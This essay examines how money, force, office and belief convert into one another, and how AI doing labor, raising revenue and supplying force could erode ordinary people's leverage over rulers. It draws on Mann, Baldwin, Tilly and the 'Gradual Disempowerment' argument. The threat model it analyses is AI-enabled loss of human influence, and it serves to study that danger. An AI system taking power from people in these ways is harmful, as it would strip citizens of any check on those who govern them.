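# Whether power stays convertible when AI supplies labor, revenue and force

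## Kinds of power and what AI might change

In the social sciences, power is the capacity to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. It comes in several kinds, and people who hold one kind can often use it to gain another. They can use money to hire soldiers, soldiers to seize money, and either to influence what people read and believe. These exchanges help explain why some governments answer to their populations and others do not.

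Most kinds of power have depended on large numbers of ordinary people to earn money, pay taxes, carry rifles and obey orders, and those people could stop. Artificial intelligence (AI) might let governments and company owners get the same work, income and force from machines. How that would affect ordinary people's influence depends on where their influence came from.

### Four kinds of power

The sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power*, a history from the earliest civilizations to modern times, distinguishes four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Mann treats each as partly independent of the others, so a country's economy, for example, does not by itself determine who commands its army.

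Economic power is control over work, goods, money and the means of production, such as land and factories. Mann traces it to the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. He regards it as the kind of power that enters most routinely into people's lives, since most people work for about a third of every day. Military power is control over organized force, which includes police and internal security services as well as armies. Political power is control over the state's binding decisions and the offices that carry them out. Cultural power is influence over what people believe, value and accept as rightful. Mann calls it ideological power because he finds the word "culture" too vague.

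Giving force its own category is unusual. Most social theorists had used only economy, politics and culture, and Max Weber had defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate violence, which makes force a part of political power. Schroeder, in *The IEMP model and its critics* (IEMP stands for ideological, economic, military and political), notes that the separation remains contentious. Coups are a good reason to keep it, because they show that a president can hold office while military officers control the armed forces, a division that usually goes unnoticed.

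Conversion means using one kind of power to obtain another, and most conversions are ordinary events. A finance ministry turns money into force by paying police officers. Militiamen who stop trucks at a roadblock and take part of the load turn force back into money. A company that hires lobbyists to rewrite a bill is buying political power, and one that buys a newspaper is seeking cultural power. Education ministries use political office to shape belief when they choose history textbooks. Belief in turn decides elections, and it becomes force when young people enlist for a cause they think just. Officers who occupy the presidential palace and name a new president have converted force into office.

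Some value is lost when one kind of power is converted into another. If half the soldiers on a payroll exist only on paper and a general pockets their wages, the state gets half the army it paid for. The conversion rate is how much of one kind of power a given amount of another yields after such losses.

A ruler is whoever controls the state, whether one person, a party or an elected government. Mass participation is the work, taxes, military service and everyday obedience of large numbers of ordinary people. A check is anything that stops a ruler from ignoring other people's interests, or leaves the ruler worse off for doing so. A constitutional court is a check if officials carry out its judgments. The prospect that dockworkers will strike is also a check, as is the prospect that a regiment will stay in its barracks when ordered into the streets. Many checks are threats to withdraw mass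 participation, but some don't depend on it. For example, a ruler can be constrained by a neighboring state's army, or by a small group of rich families who can move their money abroad.

Rulers' need for mass participation has varied in degree and form. Schroeder distinguishes despotic power, which a state exercises over society, from infrastructural power, which it exercises through society. Pre-modern empires had plenty of despotic power but very little infrastructural power; an emperor could have a minister executed and still struggle to govern a distant village. Modern democracies have much more infrastructural power than despotic power. As states extended further into society, groups in society also gained influence over the state. By the early twentieth century, in Mann's phrase, the masses in the advanced countries were "leaping onstage in the theater of power", from factories, conscript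 armies and mass parties. Infrastructural power never guaranteed popular influence, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had a great deal of both kinds of power, but it did require a great many people. Software that assesses taxes, watches streets and processes claims could extend a state's reach with far fewer people, and it is unclear why the public would then keep its influence over the state.

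### The argument from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a general argument about AI on this kind of dependence. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly produce outcomes that people want. The paper calls this alignment, a word AI researchers normally use for single AI systems, and does not mean that the outcomes are just or that everyone gets what they want. It claims that the fit between outcomes and what people want is good enough to be worth explaining, and that this fit is not automatic.

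In their explanation, people steer these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. People also steer them implicitly, without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. In the economy, this implicit steering works through wages. Firms need workers, workers spend what they earn, and firms then make what workers want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and that the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. They think implicit steering probably matters more than explicit steering. It is also easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a large economy or state work without it.

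On this account, a state needs its citizens for at least three things, one of which is tax revenue. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI systems came to produce most of what a country makes, the revenue would come from AI profits, and the government would lose less by neglecting its citizens, much like governments that depend on oil.

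Governments also depend on people for security. Soldiers, police officers and intelligence staff restrain a government in two ways. If it does too much harm to the population they come from, they might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Each of them can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance would also let a state predict unrest and stop protests before they gather.

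The law also depends on people to write, interpret and enforce it, and at every stage they use some discretion about how to apply the letter of a rule. AI systems that draft legislation and decide cases would remove much of that discretion. They might also produce law so complicated that citizens could deal with it only through another AI system.

The explicit controls would then weaken along with the implicit ones. Strikers have no leverage if their employer has a machine that does the same job, and a boycott by people with little money poses little threat. Elections might go on as before while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law meant.

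Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to rescue another moves the problem without solving it. If AI takes over paid work, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their income, so they would lose influence over the government while it gained power over them. More generally, they argue, the channels through which one system influences another work equally well for good and bad purposes. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and use their influence to make more money.

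This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps people in every post worries about rivals that no longer do. Kulveit and colleagues see the process ending with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently. People might still be comfortable, even rich by present standards, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy and leave them struggling to meet basic needs.

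Governments today plainly rely on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a causal claim about history, that governments treat people tolerably well *because* they rely on them. It supports this claim by citing scholars such as the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, but does not test it. It also leaves open how much power would pass to AI systems themselves and how much to the people who own them.

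Agrarian kingdoms present a further difficulty because their rulers depended on human labor for practically everything yet gave most of their subjects no say in government. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the cruelest regimes have relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. That reliance limits how badly rulers can treat their subjects, but it doesn't give those subjects a vote.

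### Democracy in a valley

An earlier version of the argument handles this difficulty better. In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, asked whether democracy would last, and began by noting how rare it has been. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years and then lost it.

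Garfinkel explained the recent change with a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because it subjects them to policies that common people choose. They resist less when they fear those policies less or fear revolt more, and industrialization had both effects. Landed aristocrats had good reason to fear voters, because a new government can easily divide an estate among the people who farm it. Dividing a car factory wrecks it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from some policies that voters wanted, such as schooling that produced better workers. Revolt became more threatening because workers had moved to cities, where they could gather near the seat of government, and states had begun to arm them in mass armies. Disorder also did more economic damage, because disruption at one point in a long industrial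 supply chain spreads to the rest.

Widespread automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would become pointless, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters. Without work, people would live on welfare payments or investments, and those without investments would have every reason to demand a large transfer from those with them. The rich would gain nothing from paying for other people's schooling. On this view, democracy flourishes in a "valley" between industrialization and automation, with little chance of growing before or after it.

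Medieval lords needed their peasants, but the peasants lived scattered across the countryside and found it hard to act together, so they could seldom punish a lord for ignoring them. People's power over a ruler therefore depends not only on being needed but also on being able to act together to withhold something the ruler would rather not lose.

Garfinkel did not claim much certainty. He thought theories of this sort were hard to confirm, and this one neglects culture, but he suspected that it captures a respectable part of the truth. If he had to bet, he would bet against democracy over the coming centuries. The part of his case that rests on the long historical record alone is weaker than it looks, because he named long trends that reversed, such as early modern witch-hunting, and others that never did, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but did not count how often each happens.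 His version also predicts less than that of Kulveit and colleagues, since ordinary voters lose their influence but some human elite may go on ruling.

### Labor, revenue and force

Both arguments concern AI that can do nearly all human work, and AI in late 2026 can do some of it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A later update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor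 Automation*, gave 15.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5, the highest rate measured up to then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a successor that is better at coding and reasoning, so the best rate is probably higher by now. The rate has risen very fast, but it doesn't measure the share of all jobs that AI can do. The index leaves out physical labor and projects that require dealing with other people, and therefore most of what nurses, soldiers and police officers do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

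An AI system that could do every freelance project on the list would not by doing so fund or defend a government. Supplying labor, revenue and force are separate conditions, and AI may meet them decades apart or never meet some of them.

Suppose AI takes over most office work in a country, but foreign companies own the AI and book their profits elsewhere. The government loses income tax and gains little to replace it, so it still depends heavily on its remaining taxpayers. A small state might collect large sums from data centers on its territory while most of its citizens still work in jobs that machines cannot do. It could then do without their taxes, but a general strike would still shut down the country. A poor dictatorship might buy drones and surveillance software long before any machine could run its farms or hospitals. Protesting would become more dangerous, but the regime would need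 people's work as much as ever. A rich country might automate most of its economy but keep human police, who could still refuse to fire on a crowd.

The cases differ in who loses influence and in what they could do about it, so a single date for the arrival of "advanced AI" would be of little use. For each exchange between money, force, office and belief, we need to ask who could still turn one kind of power into another if AI did the work people now do, and which checks on rulers would remain.

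## How one kind of power buys another

If money could always buy soldiers, and soldiers could always seize office, whoever gained most from AI in wealth, force or political power would soon have all three. Scholars have argued since at least the 1930s about how easily one kind of power can be converted into another.

### Energy and capital

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared power to energy. He argued that wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion were all forms of power, and that each could turn into the others but none was the source of the rest. Older military historians had treated armies in isolation, so victory seemed to depend on who happened to be in command. In Russell's day it was more common to trace everything back to economic power, which he thought was just as wrong. He didn't consider propaganda more fundamental either. It could be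 irresistible if it made opinion almost unanimous, but people with armies or money could use them to produce propaganda. Russell wanted social science to look for the laws by which one form of power changes into another.

One weakness of the comparison is that different kinds of power, such as a newspaper's influence and a regiment's force, have no common unit. Physicists can measure heat, motion and electricity in the same unit, so they can tell how much energy a motor wastes.

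The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu came closer to proposing one in *The Forms of Capital* (1986). He distinguished economic capital from cultural capital, such as an education or a degree, and social capital, the connections a person can call on. (His cultural capital belongs to individuals, and is narrower than influence over what a whole society believes.) He argued that the other types can all be derived from economic capital, but only with effort. Money buys some things immediately, but others come only through relationships maintained for years, as if for their own sake. A businessman who suddenly needs a favor from a minister, for example, cannot buy the long friendship that would secure it. Time spent choosing a personal gift may look wasted in financial terms, but it is what makes the recipient feel obliged. The giver also takes a risk, because the debt is unwritten and an ungrateful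 recipient can ignore it.

Bourdieu took labor time as the common measure of all these exchanges. He held that nothing is lost overall if we count both the labor stored up in capital and the labor needed to transform it. This is hard to test, because any shortfall could be attributed to uncounted labor. He was more convincing in showing that the exchanges take somebody's time, as they do in nearly all of his examples. AI could sharply reduce that time when it goes into routine work, such as writing to a thousand officials. It may help much less when people value the time itself, since a gift chosen by software may earn little gratitude from someone who knows how it was chosen.

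Conversion rates also change. A degree sets a rough rate between education and pay, and Bourdieu pointed out that this rate depends partly on how scarce the degree is. Families who spend years and money on a qualification may get less from it than they expected because so many other people now hold it.

### No common currency

In *Money and Power* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that treating power as a kind of money confuses a resource with a relation. He was criticizing the political scientist Karl Deutsch and the sociologist Talcott Parsons, among others, who described power as the currency of politics. On their account, citizens give a government general support, the government makes binding decisions, and power lets the two sides trade without bartering each vote for a particular favor. Money is a resource, but purchasing power is a relation in which one person gets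 another to sell something, so Robinson Crusoe had none until Friday arrived. An American quarter buys nothing from a French vending machine. An army is also a resource, and how much power it gives depends on whom its commander wants to influence and what the commander wants them to do.

Political resources are much less liquid than economic ones, as Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). The owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory without much trouble, but a government cannot easily exchange part of its ability to deter a nuclear attack for leadership of the Third World. Baldwin allowed that some resources, such as money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats, are useful in more situations than others. But he argued that none of them works in politics as money works in a market, and that some can do harm in the wrong setting. For example,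 a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose.

Strong states often fail to get their way against weak ones. Baldwin suspected that this was less often because they lacked skill or will, the usual explanation, than because observers had wrongly assumed that what works in one contest will work in another. The strong state held "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He concluded that power has no common measure and that better methods will not provide one, so scholars have to live without it.

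Baldwin also complained that scholars of international relations treated military power as the ultimate kind. Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, defended the view that force is useful for many purposes. "Fungible" means easily exchanged for something else. Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art's *Force and fungibility reconsidered* appeared in the same issue of the journal *Security Studies*. Alliances show how both could be partly right. A country that protects an ally can ask for lower tariffs or a vote at the United Nations, and the ally may well agree, so force can get results unrelated to war. But it gets them only from countries that fear an attack.

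Some of the disagreement may be about time. Daniel Drezner (2019) argues in *Power*, a paper on international relations theory, that resources are hardest to exchange in a crisis, when governments have to use what they already hold. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, could appeal to world opinion at the United Nations, but this could only supplement more direct pressure. Over decades, though, ideas can affect who gets weapons and money. AI might shorten some of these delays. A program can be copied in minutes, while a police officer takes months to train, although the drone that runs the program still has to be manufactured. Faster conversion would leave other people less time to notice what was happening and object.

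Russell and Baldwin disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Baldwin didn't deny that a government can pay soldiers, and Russell offered no unit for measuring power. They differ over whether we should expect someone with a great deal of one kind of power to obtain the others, and Baldwin, who doubts it, has the better case. For example, a company whose AI does most of a country's office work has an enormous resource, but whether it can get a law changed depends on what the legislators want and who else can give it to them.

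### Exchanges that societies forbid

The law forbids some trades that both buyer and seller would be happy to make. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), called these blocked exchanges. In most modern countries, nobody may buy a human being, a vote, a public office, a criminal verdict or a medal for bravery. Richard Arneson, in *On complex equality*, a discussion of Walzer's theory, agrees that law or custom should block some exchanges even when individuals want to make them.

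Walzer wanted to stop an advantage in one area of life from spreading to the rest. If one citizen wins an office that another wanted, the two are unequal in that respect, but Walzer found this tolerable as long as the office does not also bring better medical care or better schools for the winner's children. He preferred this approach to giving everyone the same amount of money, because he thought a movement to equalize money would end in state tyranny.

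Blocked exchanges stay blocked only while enough people enforce the rules. A clerk has to refuse a bribe, or a prosecutor has to charge the clerk who took it. Lawmakers also write these rules with particular exchanges in mind. A typical bribery law covers payments to officials. If software took over an official's work, a company could shape decisions by supplying the software, without paying any official. Other rules might remain in force but no longer matter. A ban on buying one's way out of military service makes rich and poor share a burden, but it does nothing in a country that no longer drafts anyone.

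### Wealth and military strength

Relations between states offer a rough test of how well money turns into force, since no higher authority can easily forbid the exchange. The United States had the world's largest economy by the late nineteenth century but kept a small peacetime army until about 1940, so for roughly half a century its output was a poor guide to its military strength. With weak neighbors and an ocean on either side, it hardly tried to convert its wealth into force for most of that time, so the gap doesn't show that conversion was hard. Once it tried, it became a military superpower within a few years. This took votes in Congress, millions of conscripts and millions of factory workers.

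The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that in empirical studies, the size of defense budgets, armies and stocks of equipment had predicted the winners of battles no better than a coin toss. Researchers had turned to other explanations, such as democratic institutions, Western culture and good relations between civilians and officers. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that the best single predictor of victory was a country's income per person.

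Battles are only one use of force, and a country can win most of them and still lose the war. We also cannot tell from the finding what helps richer countries win. If the advantage comes from well-schooled soldiers and competent organizations, machines could raise a country's average income without improving its army.

Beckley's later article, *The Power of Nations* (2018), argued for measuring a country's resources after subtracting what it spends on looking after its own people, instead of by gross totals such as national output. On this net measure, people add to a country's resources by producing things and reduce them by needing food, medical care and protection. If a machine takes over someone's job, only the cost of meeting that person's needs remains. A government that compared itself with its rivals in this way would then have a reason to see much of its own population as a burden.

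### The parts of a conversion

Baldwin insists on asking who is trying to get whom to do what, which suggests examining conversions one at a time and breaking each into steps. One party offers money, work or protection, or threatens to withdraw any of these, and another has to accept. People then have to carry out the bargain, and they are often not the ones who agreed to it. Some of the value is lost in the process, and someone may be able to refuse at each stage.

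How much influence an offer brings depends on how much the other side needs it. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, separated two senses of dependence. In the weaker sense, one country depends on another if events there affect it. In the stronger sense, which he thought more usual in discussions of world politics, it relies on the other for something it would be worse off without. The economist Albert Hirschman had applied the stronger sense to trade in 1945, in a passage that *Power Analysis and World Politics* quotes. The influence that country A gets over country B by trading with it depends on how much B gains from the trade, because B would lose that gain if the trade stopped. A can therefore lose its influence if B finds another supplier, even if A has as much to sell as before.

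#### A worker

Suppose the train drivers in a capital city want parliament to restore their pensions, which would cost $100 million. In return, they offer to keep the trains running. If a strike would cost the city $10 million a day and the drivers could hold out for 20 days, the strike would do $200 million of damage, so the government has good reason to settle.

The drivers have to carry out the threat themselves and lose wages while they do. Any of them can refuse to join in, and their leaders may settle for less than they could have got. Bourdieu observed that a group which lets someone speak for it gives that person a power that can be used against the group.

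Now suppose driverless trains could provide nine-tenths of the service. The same strike would do $20 million of damage, far less than the pensions would cost, and the government could wait it out. The drivers would be as skilled and united as before, but the city would no longer need them much.

Partial automation can also increase a few workers' bargaining power. If the driverless trains rely on fifty signal technicians, those technicians can stop the whole network on their own. They would have more bargaining power than any fifty drivers had, until a machine could do their job too.

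#### An owner

Protesters are blocking the road to a mine, and its owner wants to clear them. The owner offers to pay private guards to do it, but the guards have to agree to take the job and then agree again each day to carry it out. Some of the money is wasted on guards who don't turn up and on fuel that they sell on the side. Guards with cousins among the protesters may refuse to move against them. The government could also refuse the owner a license to employ guards.

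If the owner can buy patrol robots instead of hiring guards, the manufacturer has to agree only once, at the sale. Other people could still refuse, because the robots need repairs, spare parts and probably a connection to some company's AI model. That company could cut off the service, or could have trained the model to refuse such work. The government could also withhold a license. There are fewer of these people than there were guards, but some of their refusals could matter much more than one guard staying home, since a single supplier that ends its contract might stop every robot at once.

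#### A ruler

A president who wants to stay past the end of a legal term can offer officials promotion, money and protection from prosecution. This works only if judges and police commanders accept, and clerks and ordinary officers then do the work. Some will do it slowly or badly, and some will talk to journalists.

An order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to obey it. If it must pass through five people, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, it gets through about 59% of the time. If software that always obeys replaces four of them, it gets through 90% of the time. Real officials don't decide independently, though. They watch one another, so one resignation may set off several more, or everyone may go along because everyone else does. Replacing people with software also removes the chance that refusal will spread among them.

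Kulveit and colleagues warned that citizens who lived on state payments would lose influence over the government while it gained power over them. Hirschman's reasoning suggests that the government would gain power because losing the payments would hurt people more once they had no wages, even if the payments stayed the same.

### Two opposite effects of automation

Automation changes how much one kind of power can obtain of another, in two opposite ways. It removes people who could refuse, so the same money or authority obtains more. The mine owner gets more dependable force for the same spending, and more of the president's orders are carried out. But automation also removes the need for what many people offer, so the same labor, taxes or obedience obtain less, as in the drivers' strike. Both effects can widen the gap between those who hold capital or command and those whose power comes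 from being needed.

The two effects may arrive at different times, since machines may replace soldiers long before farmers, or office workers long before police. But sometimes a single machine has both effects, as when a patrol robot removes a guard's ability to refuse and the owner's reason to pay the guard.

Owners could lose influence too. Part of a rich person's influence over a government comes from its need for investment and tax revenue, and a government with its own productive AI might need less of both. Easier conversion also doesn't always leave someone stronger than their rivals. If two mine owners both replace their guards with robots, they may be as evenly matched as before, but the protesters on the road, who can't afford robots, are worse off either way.

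It is also unclear whether such gains would lead to further gains. Drezner notes that scholars disagree about whether using power tends to deplete it or produce more of it, and that both positions appear on a single page of one classic article. A company that earns more from a favorable law than it spent to get it has more to spend on influence afterward, but a government that calls in every favor to win one vote may have none left for the next.

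The argument so far rests on definitions and invented cases, but history could contradict its predictions. If taxpayers had influence because rulers needed their money, rulers who found another source of income should have conceded less to them. If subordinates restrained rulers by being able to refuse orders, rulers who could replace them with outsiders should have been harder to restrain. The argument would be weaker if many rulers had stopped needing their people's money or service and still respected their rights for generations.

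## Taxation and bargaining with the people who pay

Many scholars think the history of taxation shows that rulers listen to taxpayers because they need the money. In their account, rulers who wanted more revenue had to give something in return, and parliaments grew out of these deals. In this exchange, called tax bargaining, taxpayers comply and the ruler grants services, rights or a say in policy. It requires taxpayers to make demands and rulers to grant them. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether taxpayers make demands. Evidence that rulers grant them comes largely from history and from comparisons between countries, which make it harder to tell cause from coincidence.

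### The tax state

During the First World War the Austrian sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid proposed a field called fiscal sociology, the study of how a state's income shapes the state. The economist Joseph Schumpeter took up the idea in *The Crisis of the Tax State* (1918), when Austria faced enormous war debts.

Schumpeter began with medieval princes, who lived mainly on the income from their own lands and on customary dues. A prince's war was his own affair, and he paid for it much as he paid for his household. Mercenary armies then made war too expensive to fund this way. Princes borrowed as much as they could, then asked for money from the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns. The estates had no obligation to pay for a private quarrel, so the prince had to persuade them that the war, against the Ottomans for example, concerned everyone. Once they agreed, there was a common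 purpose, a treasury to pay for it, and officials to collect the taxes. In this sense taxes helped to create the modern state as well as fund it.

Schumpeter thought a tax state lives on other people's private income, so it has to leave them some reason to earn it. A government that owned highly productive AI systems would escape that limit. It would be more like a prince living off his own estates, except that its AI systems could be worth more than the rest of the economy.

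### From war to bargaining

The best-known account of how taxation led to political rights is Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers had armed rivals, and those who could not fight lost territory. To pay for war, rulers taxed their subjects, who hid their goods, pleaded, fled or rioted. A ruler could crush a tax revolt, but crushing every one was expensive. Rulers usually punished the ringleaders and came to terms with everybody else, for example by confirming a city's privileges or agreeing to consult an assembly.

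These arrangements outlasted the wars. Officials who had collected a wartime tax kept their posts, and an assembly that had approved one tax expected to be asked to approve the next. Tilly regarded much of what we now call citizenship as the accumulated result of such deals over taxes and military service.

The deals varied with what a ruler could extract. Dutch governments depended on merchants, who had money to lend and trade to tax, and the merchants gained great influence. Russia had few cities and little commerce, so its tsars took men and grain by force and secured the landlords' help by letting them bind peasants to the land. Both states needed revenue for war, so that need alone cannot explain who gained a say. Rulers bargained with whoever controlled what they needed, and in Russia that was the landlords, even though the peasants did the work.

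### Assets that can move

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modeled part of this history in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985). In their model, a ruler wants revenue, and the owners of taxable assets want policies that suit them. A farmer cannot move a field out of the ruler's reach, but a merchant can ship wool abroad or bury coins. If the ruler taxes the merchant heavily, much of the wool and coin disappears. The ruler may collect more by adopting some of the merchant's preferred policies, giving the merchant a reason to stay and pay. Owners of assets that can be moved or hidden should therefore win larger concessions.

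The more easily the tax base can escape, the lower the tax rate that raises the most revenue. If the share of the base that remains at a tax rate *t* is (1 − *t*)^*e*, the exponent *e* measures how readily the base shrinks, and it is low for land and high for silver. Revenue is the rate multiplied by the remaining base, *t*(1 − *t*)^*e*. It rises with the rate until *t* = 1/(1 + *e*). Beyond that point, the ruler loses more from the shrinking base than the higher rate brings in.

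Now suppose the ruler charges 20% and offers the owners a policy they value as much as a tax cut of five percentage points. The owners behave as if the rate were 15%, so more of the tax base remains, but the ruler still collects 20% of it. The last column of the table gives the extra revenue.

| *e* | Rate that brings in most | Revenue at that rate, per 100 of untaxed base | Extra revenue from the concession, at a 20% tax |
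|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 53 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 11 | 2.0 |

If the policy costs the ruler 1.5, it is worth offering only to the owners in the bottom row. The ruler would do better to offer the owners in the top row nothing and raise their taxes.

The formula treats *e* as fixed, but rulers can lower it by guarding borders, registering property and catching evaders. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024), in *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, randomly assigned property tax rates to 38,028 owners in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and found that weak enforcement limits how far the rate can rise before revenue falls. A government that enforces better can set higher rates and has less reason to offer taxpayers anything in return.

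AI could lower *e* for shopkeepers and landlords by tracing their hidden income. Owners of AI systems might keep a high *e* if they can move their computing or profits abroad, and by this reasoning they would win the concessions. Workers who lost their wages to machines would have no taxable income to move or hide, so they would no longer be part of the bargain.

### Paying without being forced

Most people pay their taxes without a visit from a collector. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but the state punishes some of those who don't. Levi argued that it depends on taxpayers expecting the ruler to keep promises and other taxpayers to pay their share. If either expectation fails, honest taxpayers start to feel foolish, and evasion can spread.

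Ordinary taxpayers have some power even if they can't move their assets, because the tax office relies on most of them paying unprompted. Suppose a country has ten million taxpayers and 95% of them pay without being pursued. The tax office has to pursue the other half a million. If people hate the government and that share falls to 60%, the office has to pursue four million, which no ordinary tax office could manage, so the government's cheapest remedy may be to make itself less hated.

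Kulveit and colleagues, citing Levi, write that even the basic functions of democratic states rely more on widespread voluntary compliance than on constant coercion. AI might make coercion easy enough to replace some of that compliance. A system that compared every bank record with every tax return could pursue four million evaders about as easily as half a million, and the government would then depend much less on taxpayers' goodwill. Many countries already reduce their reliance on voluntary payment without AI by having employers deduct income tax from wages before workers receive them, so an employee who wants to withhold tax in protest needs the employer's cooperation.

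### England after 1688

The usual example of a successful tax bargain is England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had raised money through forced loans and the sale of monopolies, and they repaid lenders late or not at all. In 1688 William of Orange displaced James II, and the settlement that followed strengthened Parliament's control over taxation and spending. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Crown gained from giving up power. A king has trouble borrowing when lenders know he can break any promise. Once Parliament could hold the government to its debts, lenders came forward, and within a decade the government was borrowing many times what the Stuarts had borrowed. North and Weingast say that citizens "agreed to provide sufficient tax revenue" in return for a greater say in government, a passage Weigel quotes in *The Participation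 Dividend of Taxation* (2020).

The surge in borrowing fits this account, but England also went to war with France in 1689, so its government had both a new reason and a new ability to borrow. The people who gained a say were a small propertied minority, while much of the new revenue came from excises on goods such as beer, which people without a vote also paid.

Boucoyannis (2015) raises the most basic objection in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, arguing that representation emerged where the state was already strong and rejecting the common view that weak states had to grant rights because they needed money. The English Parliament was already about four centuries old in 1688, so that year's revolution changed its powers but cannot explain its existence. Attending an assembly began as a legal duty, and only a strong crown could make powerful people attend and pay. On this view,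 coercion came first, and the elites who could not escape taxation were the ones with a reason to organize against the crown. Bates and Lien's argument implies the opposite, since it gives the most influence to owners who can escape taxation.

### Rulers who could see the harvest

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage looked beyond Europe and found that rulers in many early societies governed with councils or assemblies. He argued that they consulted people mostly where they had few officials of their own. Assembly members knew who had had a good harvest, information that a ruler without officials lacked. Chinese emperors had less reason to ask for anyone's consent because they built a bureaucracy early on that could survey land and collect taxes.

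*The Origin of the State* (2022), by Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, found that hierarchies and states tended to develop where people relied on cereals. It attributed this more to how easily someone could seize the crop than to how much food the land produced. Cereals ripen at a known time and have to be stored, so a tax collector can arrive at the harvest and take a share. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after it is dug up. The evidence does not directly measure consent, but it supports the broader idea that rulers who can see and seize output can do without much cooperation.

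Stasavage and Boucoyannis seem to disagree about whether weak or strong rulers produced representation. They may be explaining different things, since a weak ruler has reason to consult local people, but only a strong one can bring them regularly to a national assembly. Even so, the disagreement leaves us unsure whether a more capable state endangers representation or helps make it possible.

An experiment in a Congolese city shows how much local knowledge can raise tax revenue. In *Local Elites as State Capacity*, Balan, Bergeron and colleagues randomly assigned either state agents or city chiefs, who know their neighbors, to collect taxes in neighborhoods with a total of 45,162 properties. Compared with state agents, the chiefs raised compliance by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 43%, but they also took more bribes. A government that could estimate each household's income from satellite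 images and payment records might not need the chiefs for their knowledge, and would then no longer need to keep them content.

Stasavage's history is somewhat reassuring for countries that are already democracies. He argued that assemblies could coexist with a strong bureaucracy if they were established first, as in England, but that a bureaucracy built first left little room for them. AI that could run a tax system would arrive in some countries after centuries of parliamentary government and in others before parliament had any real power.

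### What taxpayers ask for

Historical cases such as these have persuaded many people that taxation improves government. ODI, a development think tank, notes that scholars have also linked revenue pressure to the French king's decision to call the Estates General in 1789 and to the American rebellion of 1776. It adds that scholars question whether the argument holds for developing countries today. Researchers can run experiments in those countries to test it.

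In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, where almost nobody had ever paid property tax, sent collectors door to door for the first time. They visited a randomly chosen set of the city's 356 neighborhoods, where they wrote a tax number on each house, asked for the tax and gave a printed receipt to anyone who paid. In the other neighborhoods, owners still had to go to the tax ministry to pay. Weigel found that 11.6% of owners paid in the visited neighborhoods, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

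The government also held town hall meetings and put out a drop box for anonymous evaluations of its work. In the neighborhoods without collectors, 16% of people used at least one of these. The campaign raised that by about five percentage points, or nearly a third. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in motorcycle taxi fares and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

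It isn't clear that bargaining explains this. In the taxed neighborhoods, residents who had paid were no more likely to participate than those who hadn't, which counts against the idea that people took part because paying made them feel entitled to something. Residents were more likely to participate if the collectors had registered them. That fits bargaining well, since people who haven't paid yet can still threaten not to. Most of the comments at the meetings asked for better services or more of a say in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" But some people who had already paid also took part, and they could no longer make that threat for the year. The campaign may also have convinced residents that the government was worth lobbying, because they came to believe that it had more revenue and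 wasted less of it.

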